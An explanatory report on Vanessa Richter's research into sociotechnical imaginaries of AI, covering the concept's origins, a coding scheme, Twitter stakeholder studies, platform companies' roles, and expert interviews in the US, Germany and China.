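# Vanessa Richter on sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence

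## What is a sociotechnical imaginary, and why does Richter apply the idea to AI?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a publicly shared vision of a future society built around a technology, one that institutions support with money, rules and other resources. The term comes from science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technologies and live with the results. It first appeared in Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and scholars have since applied it to smart cities, search engines and satellite imagery. Vanessa Richter, a media and communication researcher, applies it to artificial intelligence by studying how companies, governments, academics, journalists and campaigners compete to decide what AI will be for.

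Richter is a postdoctoral researcher in the Platform Governance, Media and Technology Lab at ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's centre for media and communication research. She joined the centre in 2021 and worked on *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, a project with the University of Zurich that compared China, Germany and the US. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and its Swiss counterpart funded the project, according to ZeMKI's *New Publication Explores Global AI Imaginaries* (2025). Three chapters of her dissertation, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), came out of it. She defended the dissertation at the University of Amsterdam on 11 February 2026, with Thomas Poell and Christian Katzenbach as supervisors. Much of the work is co-authored. Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer wrote the chapter that sets out the approach, *Imaginaries of AI* (2023). Richter developed the outline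 with Katzenbach and drafted the main text, which all three then reworked.

### From imagined nations to imagined technologies

The idea that imagination helps hold institutions together predates its use in studies of technology. In 1983, Benedict Anderson described the nation as an imagined community because its members picture themselves as one people, though most will never meet. In 2003, the philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to everyday conduct, arguing that people share a sense of what is normal in their dealings with one another and that this sense shifts as groups challenge it. Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer take from both writers the fairly modest premise that what people jointly imagine is part of how they order their lives.

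Jasanoff and Kim extended this idea to technology. Researchers in their field had long argued that no technology has a fixed path of development, and that the engineers, officials, firms and users who shape it could have shaped it differently. Jasanoff and Kim wanted to know what part visions of the future play in those decisions. They defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects. These visions present a future as one that can and should be attained.

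This early version centred on the state. Imaginaries always went together with "active exercises of state power", by which Jasanoff and Kim meant officials choosing priorities, allotting funds and building infrastructure. In their nuclear comparison, American authorities presented themselves as the responsible regulators of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment", while South Korean authorities pursued "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement, and Jasanoff and Kim hold that their imaginaries underlay the difference.

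In 2015, Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared idea of a social order that science and technology make possible and that supports them in turn. The definition no longer mentions nations, so companies, research communities and civic groups can also have imaginaries, provided that a group shares the vision and organisations have helped it last.

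### Imaginaries, frames and narratives

Richter and her co-authors use two features to distinguish a sociotechnical imaginary from a frame, a term communication researchers already had. An imaginary concerns a development that has not happened yet or is happening far away, and states or other powerful actors commit resources to bring it about or prevent it. A frame stresses some aspects of an issue over others, as when a newspaper treats facial recognition mainly as a threat to privacy. It can do this without picturing a future society or involving any spending.

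Their main example of the difference comes from *Talking AI into Being* (2021), in which Bareis and Katzenbach read fourteen documents on national AI strategy from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between 2017 and 2021. They wanted to know how governments turn a vague technology into an apparently unavoidable national task.

The story was much the same in every country. It presents AI as either an unprecedented break or the next step in a proud national history, but inevitable in both cases. It says that rival countries are competing for AI, so prosperity and security depend on keeping up, and that the country needs leadership because nobody can be sure where AI will lead. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership fits poorly with the claim that AI is inevitable, because it is hard to see what leaders could still steer if AI arrives like a force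 of nature.

The countries shared a similar narrative about AI, but their imaginaries, the futures they pictured, differed a good deal. German officials pictured AI in manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and tied it to self-determination and social participation. French officials described a humanist mission in health care and clean transport, and President Macron warned against technology as a form of control. The Trump administration promised to free industry from regulation and empower the American worker. Chinese planners described monitoring and early-warning systems that would keep society stable.

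The finding illustrates one part of the distinction well, since Bareis and Katzenbach show that four governments pictured four different societies. It illustrates the other part, about resources, less well, because they drew both the narratives and the imaginaries from the same texts and did not measure whether each government's spending matched the society it pictured.

### Why AI in particular

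Richter and colleagues think the concept suits AI because AI "seems to be in a formative phase", both as a technology and in the public mind. The term "AI" is also open to interpretation. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers have used the label both for systems that follow rules people wrote, such as a credit score computed from income and place of residence, and for machine learning, in which a system works out its own rules from data. In public debate, the meaning changes with the speaker's purpose, so much that Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer say AI can be regarded as an imaginary in its own right.

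The vagueness of the term "AI" concerns them because governments and companies are committing very large sums to it. Whoever persuades a ministry that AI means competitive factories, medical diagnosis, or public order has a chance to influence which research it pays for and which rules it writes. The chapter's examples come mostly from industry. Technology companies lobbied on the European Union's digital rules and on American bills that could have brought large investments into AI research, and in public they presented AI as both inevitable and necessary. The worry is that other possible lines of development, and the interests of people with less of a voice, will then be overlooked.

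The phase may have been less formative than the chapter claims. Two years earlier, Bareis and Katzenbach had already described "a process of closure", in which many sectors took AI for granted, and Katzenbach co-wrote both texts. The two judgements are compatible if it was settled that societies would adopt AI, but still open who would control the systems, for what purposes and under which laws. Richter repeats the claim of a formative phase in her 2026 dissertation but qualifies it with "arguably".

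### A complaint and a coding scheme

Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer recommend the concept but call it underdeveloped, both as theory and as a research tool, since studies apply it in considerably different ways. They also say scholars have paid too little attention to rival visions of the same technology in the same place at the same time. Jasanoff's 2015 definition makes these rivals easy to overlook because it requires a vision to be collectively held and institutionally stable. A researcher who takes that wording literally will find the visions that prevailed and miss their competition with others.

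Mager and Katzenbach (2021) make a related point in the subtitle of *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, where they describe these imaginaries as "multiple, contested, commodified". Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne also review the concept in *Shaping the future* and call for further work on how imaginaries relate to neighbouring concepts, how they endure, and which media they spread through.

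The 2023 chapter lists what a workable method would have to record: who puts the vision forward, which aspect of AI it concerns, why it is supposed to be desirable, how far it reaches in time and space, how certain it is, and whom it affects. In 2025 Brause, Schäfer, Katzenbach, Mao, Richter and Zeng published such a method in the journal *Convergence*. They define sociotechnical imaginaries in public communication as "publicly constructed visions of (un)desirable socio-technical futures", a definition that Richter quotes. These visions can guide action, mobilise resources, and lay out how to reach or prevent the future in question.

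The bracketed "un" lets researchers treat a warning about mass unemployment or human extinction in the same way as a sales pitch. Jasanoff had already written in 2015 of futures "to be shunned and avoided", a phrase that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, but her definition mentioned only desirable ones. The other change is from "institutionally stabilized" to "publicly constructed", which is a weaker requirement. On a plain reading, a vision counts as an imaginary once somebody has presented it publicly, whether or not a ministry has adopted it.

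The new definition makes the contest visible, but it weakens the distinction between an imaginary and a frame, because an imaginary now only has to be able to mobilise resources. In her dissertation, Richter returns to a stricter test, reserving "AI imaginaries" for the dominant visions, which people share widely enough to affect society's larger decisions. By that standard, a single company's manifesto is an attempt to create an imaginary, and a researcher would need other evidence to know whether it succeeded.

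A coder reads each text or transcript and notes six things: the proponent, the type of AI, the vision, its desirability, its place and time, and its implications. Richter and co-author Jing Zeng coded 40 expert interviews this way. Certainty, which was on the 2023 list, has no code of its own.

### The six codes on one statement

*Personal Superintelligence* is a one-page statement that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 30 July 2025. It is short enough to code in full. The coding below is this report's own illustration, not a result from Richter's project.

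A coder would enter Meta as the **proponent**, with its founder as spokesman, because Zuckerberg signs as "Mark" and moves between "I" and "Meta believes". But the text also contains another vision, which Zuckerberg attributes to unnamed "others in the industry" who supposedly want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". A careful coder would enter this as Meta's portrait of its rivals, not as evidence of what they want.

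For the **type of AI**, Zuckerberg uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it. The word usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. He begins with AI systems that have started to improve themselves and, a few paragraphs later, describes an assistant that uses a pair of glasses to see and hear what its owner does. The coder should record both because they are very different, and a reader who accepts that the first is imminent is more likely to consider the second a sensible purchase.

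The **vision** is that everyone will have a personal superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends. People will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting".

On **desirability**, Zuckerberg calls himself "extremely optimistic" and says individuals will gain more power over their own lives. He presents the rival future as undesirable. A coder who followed the 2015 definition to the letter would have to leave that future out, and would lose the contrast on which his appeal depends. It also helps to ask for whom a future is desirable, since Meta sells smart glasses and would benefit if they became people's main computers.

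On **place and time**, Zuckerberg is specific only about time. He writes of the "coming years" and treats the rest of this decade as the "decisive period". Unlike the national strategies, he names no country, only "everyone" and the "billions of people" who use Meta's products. He also writes that AI will be a new era in some ways and a continuation of old trends in others, and recalls that 90% of people were farmers 200 years ago. Bareis and Katzenbach found governments telling the same two stories of rupture and legacy.

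The **implications** are what the vision requires of people and institutions. Meta will build "massive infrastructure" and deliver the technology through its own products. Because superintelligence raises new safety risks, the company must also be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it publishes for others to use and adapt. In the *Fortune* article *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) read this as a shift and a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open-source releases. That could matter more to outside developers who build on Meta's models than anything in the statement about friendship.

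The coding has no code for certainty, so a coder has to record it under the vision or drop it. That loses information, because how sure a speaker sounds strongly affects how an audience receives a promise. Zuckerberg, for example, calls the self-improvement of Meta's systems "undeniable" and superintelligence "in sight", yet he says only that the decade "seems likely" to be decisive.

### Do visions move money?

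All of this comes from a text, which shows what somebody said but not whether saying it changed anything. Meta may have planned its data centres before Zuckerberg wrote the text, in which case the vision explains the spending to the public but did not cause it. The same doubt applies to much of the research on AI imaginaries, and it is the most serious objection to that research.

Bareis and Katzenbach draw on the sociology of expectations to explain how a vision of a technology can help bring it about. Someone announces that a technology could do a certain thing. Others begin to treat the possibility as a promise, and the promise later becomes a requirement that engineers must meet and politicians must fund to avoid losing face. Money, laws and institutes then make it hard to change course. Richter similarly writes that a vision in public circulation may act as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

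Bareis and Katzenbach did not test this, though it is plausible and probably happens sometimes. They state that their analysis "does not primarily focus on content" such as funding and regulation, and that they looked at the structure of the arguments instead. They base their claim about lock-in on earlier theory and say only that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects". Strategy papers often contain both budgets and visions, but that doesn't show which came first.

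The same documents could have come about in at least two other ways. First, officials may decide on an investment for ordinary reasons and then use a vision to justify it. The STEPS Centre, a research centre at the University of Sussex, quotes a line from a Harvard platform for the field, "Imagined futures help justify new investments", which doesn't imply that the imagined futures caused the investments. An employee of a technology company told Richter something similar, that critics inside and outside the industry joke about the ever-new words that give a money-making product a higher purpose. Second, the vision and the investment could have a common cause. Germany's large manufacturing sector, for example, could produce both a vision of AI in factories and subsidies for it, without either influencing the other. Bareis and Katzenbach themselves say that the imaginaries reflect the cultural,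 political and economic differences between the countries. Those differences make the effect of the imaginaries hard to isolate.

A defender could reply that visions and institutions shape each other continuously, so it is a mistake to demand a one-way cause. That may well be right, but mutual shaping still includes some influence of the vision on the institution. If there were none, the imaginary would just be a frame that existed alongside a budget, and the distinction that Richter and her co-authors draw would matter little.

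The most direct evidence that the vision changed a decision would be dated drafts, minutes and budget proposals showing that officials faced several options, appealed to the vision, and chose differently from how they had been leaning. Testimony from the people who decided would also help, although they have strong reason to remember their motives favorably. Richter meant to interview political actors but found them hard to reach, so she turned to experts who had advised government agencies.

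The other approach is comparison, and the nuclear study is still a good model for it. The United States and South Korea reacted differently to Chernobyl, and the accident itself cannot explain that difference because it was the same for both. Differences between the countries other than their visions might still explain it. A stronger design would compare places with similar industries and different visions, or follow one country through a change of government that replaced the vision while the economy stayed roughly the same.

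The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 offers a natural test for AI, because governments everywhere had to respond to it and the documents that Bareis and Katzenbach analysed were all written earlier. A researcher could use the four imaginaries to predict what each country would go on to fund and regulate, make rival predictions from the size of its industries and its earlier spending, and see which were more accurate. The test would have to include visions that had plenty of public support but attracted no money, because studying only successful visions will always make visions look powerful.

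## Who shapes the public debate about AI?

When Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer wrote their 2023 chapter, the usual view was that industry led the public debate about AI. The chapter drew on earlier studies that had found that companies dominated news coverage of AI in Britain, Germany and China. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen put this finding in the title of their 2018 report on British media, *An Industry-Led Debate*.

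Fischer and Puschmann (2021) collected over 16,000 articles and posts published between 2005 and 2020 by leading German media and specialist blogs. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together, and sorted the resulting 18 topics into three areas. Business made up 42.5%, social and political matters 31.5%, and technology 26%, according to *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* from CAIS, a German institute for internet research. Business was the largest area but fell well short of half, so "dominated" overstates its share. The figures also measure topics rather than who spoke. For example, an article about a trade union fighting automated dismissals might well fall under business, even if companies would not have welcomed it.

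The more recent *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* examined the suspicion that journalists favour businesspeople such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk, using coverage in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and entrepreneurs appeared most often, with almost equal frequency. But businesspeople's practical knowledge of developing AI still outweighed scientific knowledge of how it works and professional assessment of its effects. This could be explained if many of the scientists were experts in other fields, such as professors of education concerned about homework.

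Counting the speakers in news coverage can miss who chose the subject, because a reporter can quote sceptical professors in a story prompted by a company's announcement. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and articles in the *New York Times*. Bareis attributes the hype around chatbots to privileged technology figures and a media frenzy that reinforced each other.

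### Ten years of retweets

Richter, Daria Dergacheva, Vasilisa Kuznetsova and Katzenbach studied who was heard on AI on Twitter in Germany and the United States between 2012 and 2021. Their article, *Who's driving the AI hype in its formative phase?*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026. Anyone could post on Twitter, though few people were heard, whereas newspaper studies depend on whom journalists choose to quote.

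They sort stakeholders by sector (industry, politics, academia, media or civil society) and by level (an individual, a sub-division of an organisation, a whole organisation or an association of organisations). In industry, the four levels might be a chief executive, the company's AI lab, the company itself and its trade association.

Richter added the levels because power differs within sectors and even within one company. For example, a speechwriter for a technology company told her about "this vision of AI everywhere". A week earlier, one of his colleagues had told her about the jokes critics make about such language. If Richter had coded by sector alone, she would have recorded both of them as "industry".

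In May 2022 the team downloaded tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence, adding #KI and #KünstlicheIntelligenz for the German set. They ranked accounts by how often other users retweeted them and took the top 100 for each language and year, a total of 1,000 accounts per language. They and two student assistants then coded every account twice by hand. They also worked out each account's country from its profile, web address and language, because Richter could not rely on Twitter to sort search results by location.

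*German and English Sociotechnical Imaginaries in the AI Debate* (Bruns, 2023), a media scholar's notes on a conference talk by Richter, is the fullest public account of the early results. In the German debate, media accounts were the largest group at first, but research, government and NGO accounts gradually replaced them. National and supranational bodies also became more prominent, partly because of discussion about AI regulation in the European Union. In the English-language debate, media and celebrity accounts gave way to industry and, more recently, to technology influencers.

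The published article keeps this contrast. ZeMKI's *New publication about stakeholders in the US and German AI discourse* (2026) reports that German stakeholders became institutionalised, meaning that organisations became established in the debate, while the types and levels of stakeholder in the American data shifted strongly.

Companies came to dominate only one of the two debates, even though the platform, decade and method were the same for both countries. This is decent evidence against a general rule that industry dominates. Part of the difference could still come from language, because a German manufacturer with customers worldwide may well tweet about AI in English, and a German-language sample would miss those tweets.

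The American result also depends on how technology influencers are classified. Richter's codebook, the instructions for the coders, defines one as a blog or influencer with more than 1,000 followers. It lists "tech influencers" and "public figures" with the other types of account but gives them the last two numbers, 18 and 19, after those for the levels, which suggests that the team added them late. Influencers do not fit neatly into the five sectors, since someone who sells courses on using AI is in business, while someone who reviews gadgets is closer to the media. Companies appear to dominate the US debate if influencers are counted as industry, but share the lead with a new sort of commentator if influencers are counted as media.

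The ranking also calls for caution because Twitter's users were never a cross-section of the public. Richter acknowledges this but defends the platform as a good place to follow stakeholders. The ranking leaves out people who were rarely retweeted, probably including many of those whom AI systems affect most. Retweets measure how widely tweets circulate, not whether people agree with them, so accounts that routinely retweet one another would climb the list without persuading anybody. And because the team downloaded ten years of tweets at once, they had to reconstruct by hand some accounts that had since changed or disappeared.

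The analysis does not cover China. The project originally planned a similar analysis of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, according to the University of Bremen's *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*. The team tried, but Weibo's structure and use differed too much from Twitter's for a reasonable comparison. This gap is unfortunate because China is the country where one would most expect the state to lead.

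The largest gap in the Twitter study, at least for a theory of imaginaries, is that the coders recorded which accounts got attention but not which future those accounts described. For example, a German ministry that retweets a carmaker's plans for AI is a government account spreading an industrial vision. One has to turn to the interviews to learn what the participants wanted.

### Companies that also run the venue

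In the later chapters of her dissertation, Richter argues that platform corporations such as Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and ByteDance have a dual role, which she calls a conflict of interest. They develop AI, so they have a stake in how people picture it. They also run the services where other people discuss it, and there they write the rules, suspend accounts and design the systems that determine which posts people see.

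Richter calls such companies "multifaceted stakeholders", meaning that each acts in industry, governance, media and academia at the same time. *Social Media Platforms as Multi-Sided Stakeholders* (Richter, 2022), a conference paper on Alphabet's YouTube, contains an earlier version of the idea with four slightly different roles: YouTube develops AI, uses it to recommend and moderate videos, makes programmes about it, and mediates between the many groups that post on the site.

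The preliminary findings mostly concern what YouTube left out when it discussed AI. Its pages explaining how the service works avoided the term "AI", although YouTube uses machine learning to recommend videos and help detect hate speech and plagiarism. In 2019 the company released *The Age of A.I.*, an eight-part series about the use of AI in various industries, which did not include online platforms. Richter interprets the omission as a way of obscuring YouTube's own role. That could be right, though a producer might also have decided that a recommendation system would not interest viewers.

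Richter also followed five YouTube channels that comment on influencers and their work. The creators criticised YouTube's use of AI and worried that sorting videos to make the site "safer" could leave critical voices harder to find. This matters more than a missing episode because it concerns how YouTube treats other speakers. But the creators only suspect it, since they cannot see how the ranking works, and anyone whose audience shrinks has a motive to blame the ranking. Richter was also able to find their complaints on YouTube. To find out whether they are right, a researcher would have to compare how widely YouTube recommends similar videos that do and do not criticise the company.

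### Meta in four roles

The model is most developed in the case study of Meta. Richter collected separate material for each role and, in each set, examined how Meta establishes itself in the sector, whom it addresses, which imaginaries it promotes, and how others respond. She followed the company's communication from 2018 to 2025.

For **research**, she used material from Meta's academic initiatives and educational programmes. Her sources include a 2018 *Fast Company* article in which Facebook, as Meta was then called, insisted that it was not taking too much talent from universities, and a 2023 piece by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, titled *Zuckerberg and Meta Reach Deep into Academia*. Meta can influence what academics study as well as what the public hears about it.

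The **industry** material consists of corporate statements, public relations and marketing. It includes material on Advantage+, a product that uses AI to optimise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The source list also includes Zuckerberg's statement on superintelligence.

To study **governance**, Richter read Meta's AI principles, policies and user guidelines. Meta sets the rules for what people may do with AI on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, while also taking part in the political debate over what laws governments should write on AI.

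The **media** role covers Meta's Newsroom, where it publishes its own news, and the company's wider public communication about AI. Platform companies have long resisted being called media companies, and Richter cites a 2017 article by Napoli and Caplan on why they resist the label and why they are wrong. The label matters because editors are usually held responsible for what they choose to show.

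Richter concludes that Meta occupies all these roles simultaneously and shapes the debate in ambiguous ways. The first claim is convincing, since Meta's own documents show it is active in each sector. It is less clear that the combination is new, because oil companies and large AI developers without social networks also fund university research, lobby governments and run press offices. Meta differs from them in that it also hosts the debate, though the evidence on how this affects the debate is thinner. Richter examined how people on Meta's platforms received its visions, but documents and public reactions cannot establish that its algorithms favored those visions.

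There is better evidence that other media spread Meta's message. *Behold the metaverse* (Lucia, Vetter and Adubofour, 2025) analysed 428 media items that responded to Zuckerberg's 2021 announcement of the metaverse, a virtual world in which people were supposed to work and socialise. Most of the items amplified the company's message, despite objections from regulators and non-governmental groups. The subject was not AI, but the case shows that widespread coverage does not guarantee the future a company describes, since the metaverse did not become part of most people's daily lives.

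### Three companies and many creators

Richter and Thomas Poell, one of her supervisors, compared Meta with Alphabet and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to find out how visions of what platforms are for became entangled with visions of AI over about 25 years. They relied on earlier scholarship for the period up to 2018. To study the years since, they read policy updates, interviews with chief executives, blog posts, press coverage and responses on social media, looking for moments when the companies' visions clashed with what others expected of them.

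They conclude that platform imaginaries "are not stable entities". Companies, content providers, regulators, civic organisations and users negotiate these imaginaries and then organise what they do on the platforms around them. This is a useful correction to the idea that chief executives can determine the future by announcing it. The negotiation also makes influence harder to measure, because a company that changes its language after a scandal may be yielding to pressure or just improving its marketing. The comparison and the Meta study were both under review at journals when Richter completed the dissertation, and neither appears to have been published since, so their claims may still change.

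The users in that list deserve more attention than the typology gives them. In another conference paper, *TikTok's AI Hype*, Richter (2024) mapped the hashtags on TikTok videos about AI and analysed what their creators said. Three genres stood out: videos showing off AI tools, especially image generators; lists of the "best" tools for some task; and educational videos, including critical ones. Content farms, which turn out large numbers of easily copied clips, produced much of the first two genres, while media outlets and individual commentators produced most of the third.

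She found four attitudes to AI in these videos:

- **Mystification** presents AI as fast-moving and inherently life-changing.
- **Futurism**, common in videos about AI girlfriends and avatars, treats its spread into everyday life as inevitable.
- **Pragmatism** treats AI as a limited tool, still unfinished, that saves people time.
- **Realism** stresses how complicated the technology is and who should be responsible for it.

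The mystification was especially strong in clips from content farms, and Richter traces it to a trend set by large corporations. If she is right, a company's picture of AI can spread through people it doesn't employ or pay, because astonishment gets views. These results are preliminary too, and the paper gives no figures for how common each attitude was. They still suggest that counting speakers by sector will miss a good deal of corporate influence.

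### Does industry dominate or not?

The dissertation seems to give two answers on whether industry dominates the debate. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, the dissertation's version of a 2025 journal article, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2026) describe industry's strong position as an international phenomenon that is particularly evident in the US. Richter adds in her summary that their interviews exposed "the rising agenda-setting force of tech elites". Yet she concludes that "no individual stakeholder group entirely dominates the debate".

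Strictly speaking, the word "entirely" prevents a contradiction, since a group could supply four out of five quotations in the news without entirely dominating it. The word also makes the sentence easy to defend but not very informative, because hardly any group in an open society would dominate the news entirely.

A better way to reconcile the statements is to separate raising a subject from winning the argument about it. Richter writes that regulators and researchers have to respond to the imaginaries that are gaining ground, by either reinforcing or contesting them. Companies could therefore decide what everyone talks about and still lose many of the arguments. Their control over the agenda also has limits. In the German Twitter debate, the EU's plans for regulation helped make public bodies prominent, and companies had to respond to politicians.

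By sector, it may be true that no group dominates the debate, but Richter's own model of multifaceted stakeholders suggests this could be misleading about firms. If Meta and Alphabet act in academia, media and governance as well as industry, a debate can look balanced by sector while a few companies are involved in every part of it. For example, a professor with a corporate grant counts as academia.

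The dissertation does not settle which of these is closer to the truth. Industry probably led the American Twitter debate by 2021, though the influencers are the main reason for doubt. In Germany, the evidence suggests a more mixed debate, both on Twitter and in the newspapers after ChatGPT. To go further, researchers would have to record each speaker's employer and funders as well as their sector, and trace who raised each subject first. Richter's two-way typology includes neither, though both would be fairly easy to add.

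## What futures did experts in the United States, Germany and China describe?

Richter, Katzenbach and Jing Zeng, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich, interviewed 40 AI experts in 2022 and 2023. They wanted to know which visions of AI dominate in each country, and how the countries and sectors relate to one another. They published the results in the *Journal of Science Communication* in April 2025.

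### Whom they interviewed

| | Industry | Academia | Media | NGOs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Germany | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Academics are the largest group of interviewees, and only nine interviewees came from industry. The table has no column for government, so when the article attributes a vision to a government, it relies on what advisers and other observers said.

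Richter drew up a shortlist from an expert survey in spring 2022 and from the Twitter ranking. The team then wrote to people directly and asked those they met for introductions, a method called snowball sampling. Email worked well in Germany. In the US, many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Richter made two trips there to build trust. Zeng interviewed the Chinese experts in person in 2023, through her own network. Most of them would not let her record because they feared the consequences.

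The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The authors applied the six codes described earlier, wrote a memo on each interview, and then used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language expresses and maintains power. They looked for common themes, traced how visions spread among groups, and compared the countries in light of their politics and culture. They call the visions they found "dominant" but do not report how many people described each one, so readers have to rely on their judgement.

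### Nine imaginaries

In **Germany**, government bodies, industry associations and NGOs support what the authors call the "AI race for sovereignty". In this vision, well-regulated innovation gives the country a strong economic position, and German and European rules serve as a model for others. One interviewee called this "the way for digital sovereignty", meaning roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on.

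Academics were the main promoters of "AI as a tool in human control", which NGOs and companies now also support. In this future, AI helps people with practical tasks, but people remain responsible for the results: "a human has to be in charge and make the final decision". Its supporters want to calm a debate that they think is too influenced by the *Terminator* films.

Industry, campaign groups close to it, and trade unions favour "AI cooperation for innovation". They hope to compete globally through partnerships across sectors and borders, because "anyone who only thinks in terms of national borders has already lost". They also find the European approach to regulation too general and want separate rules for specific applications. Supporters of sovereignty disagree with them mainly on this point, because they see European rules as a competitive advantage. The study included only two German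 interviewees from industry, so it cannot show how widely companies hold either view.

In the **United States**, the government and industry lobbyists promote a vision of an "AI race for global (political) dominance". In this vision, AI will keep the country economically and politically ahead, provided that Washington funds research and doesn't copy European regulation. One interviewee said its supporters want the US to "continue to be a dominant player". Several interviewees who described this vision did not share it, and thought it showed how poorly people understand AI.

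Companies also present "AI as a key technology for the future". They promise benefits for society and want Silicon Valley to be central to regulating it. One interviewee said "there's a marketing aspect to it that can't be ignored". Most large companies have set up ethics departments and published AI principles, but interviewees said these departments had little power.

Academics, NGOs, journalists and some industry researchers respond with "AI as a tool", a counter-imaginary much like the German one. They expect both harm and progress from AI. As one of them put it, "a hammer does nothing", so they hold people accountable for which of these AI brings.

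In **China**, interviewees from various groups saw AI as a "trust-worthy all-purpose solution" to social problems. They expected it to get loans to poor people, reduce crime through facial recognition, and help with an ageing population. One interviewee, asked why privacy worried people less in China than in the West, said that fears about data depend on imagining what could go wrong, while the "visible benefits and everyday convenience" are already there.

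The missing interviews matter most for this finding. Independent campaign groups on AI are rare in China, and journalists would speak to the researchers only privately, so the claim that the public trusts these systems came from academics and people in industry. They may be right, but the sample leaves out the people most likely to know of complaints.

The other two Chinese imaginaries are much gloomier. "China as a stumbling AI superpower" combines national ambition with doubts about whether the country can achieve it. One interviewee compared making advanced chips to building airplanes, which China had also struggled with. The other imaginary criticizes a technology culture that prefers quick returns to basic research: "Last year, it was the metaverse; this year, it's LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Another expert said, "China's tech industry needs idealism".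 This imaginary diagnoses the present more than it describes a future, so it fits the project's own definition of an imaginary poorly.

Richter could not read the Chinese material and left the ten transcripts and memos entirely to Zeng. Most of the conversations were not recorded, so the quotations probably come largely from translated notes, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their exact wording. The criticism itself seems credible, since people who feared being recorded had little to gain from inventing it.

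### Two accounts from one company

Richter's dissertation opens with the speechwriter and the colleague who told her about the jokes. The speechwriter, whom she calls Tom, was easy to book, joined the video call exactly on time and had a polished answer to every question. He told her that AI was still in "the infancy stage", that everyone else would soon be trying to catch up, and that his company was in it "for the scale game".

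Richter had met his colleague off the record. Arranging the meeting had taken several people, personal introductions and some hesitation, and they met in an empty wine bar outside the city to protect the colleague's anonymity. The colleague also began by describing AI as a great economic and social undertaking. She got to the jokes later, and to the words "trustworthy, responsible, fair", which companies use to dignify a product.

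So the colleague had started with the public version, and a researcher with less time might have heard only that. Another American interviewee described a milder form of the same split, in which the company says "AI" in public while staff talk among themselves about "specific types of model functions".

Two people cannot show what a whole workforce thinks. Tom is a professional speechwriter, and someone who agrees to meet a researcher in secret is more likely than most to have a grievance. But the contrast does raise a problem for the theory, because Jasanoff's definition requires a vision to be both publicly performed and collectively held. At least some of the company's staff did not hold the vision it performed.

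The interview setting probably influenced what people said. Most American interviews were in person, often in cafés, while most German ones were on Zoom. The gap between public and private accounts may therefore look wider in the US partly because Americans had a better chance to speak freely.

### Money and people moving between sectors

Interviewees in all three countries described close ties between universities and industry. In the US, technology companies help pay for large research institutes such as Stanford's HAI and Berkeley's BAIR, and in return get access to future recruits. One interviewee said some universities had "long been the revolving door" for people who start and fund technology companies. Academics worried about losing colleagues to industry, because universities do the basic, experimental and ethical research that companies have no commercial reason to do.

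American campaign groups also depend on industry money, though they often oppose industry's views. Several interviewees had moved repeatedly between companies, universities and campaign groups, so it was unclear whether they spoke for their employers or themselves. One interviewee wanted institutes to be "fully transparent" about their funding.

German academics distinguished more clearly between their work and industry's, and turned down some collaborations, especially on weapons. The ties are still close, as members of the AI labs at Siemens and Volkswagen often hold professorships, and the professors who run the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence work directly with companies. Companies' only link to campaign groups is often funding, which helps the companies look socially responsible. In China, where the government sets the direction, many professors are prominent in the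 AI industry, and interviewees regretted that university research lags behind industry research.

Richter and colleagues conclude that the common belief that academics and campaigners keep industry in check "needs to be challenged". Their evidence is enough to show that these groups depend on industry, but not that the funding changes what they say, and the American "AI as a tool" critique comes largely from the sectors that industry funds. These sectors might be more critical without that funding, but testing this would require comparing funded and unfunded groups.

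The sampling probably also exaggerates the ties. Richter looked for experts with experience in several sectors, and people recruited through introductions tend to know one another. Her American contacts referred her to people across industry, universities and NGOs, while German referrals more often stayed within a sector or connected media and NGOs. Richter reasonably reads this as a difference between the countries, but the referrals also determined whom she interviewed.

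### What each country means by a race

Experts in all three countries mentioned the idea of an AI race. Richter's interview guide had no question about one, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the recruitment letter announced a comparison of "major countries in AI development", which may well have led the experts to think about rivalry.

The experts differed in what they hoped their countries would gain from AI. The Germans wanted their country to stay relevant between two much larger economies, and thought it could do so only as part of a Europe that distinguished itself through regulation. The Americans wanted theirs to remain first, an aim the paper links to a long tradition of American exceptionalism. The Chinese interviewees took pride in their country's ambitions but kept comparing it with others. They cited ChatGPT as the kind of innovation China lacked, and the EU's data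 protection law, the GDPR, as a "perfect protocol".

Experts in all three countries feared falling behind, which the authors call an "AI imposter syndrome". American experts worried that China would overtake the United States, while Chinese experts doubted that China could catch up.

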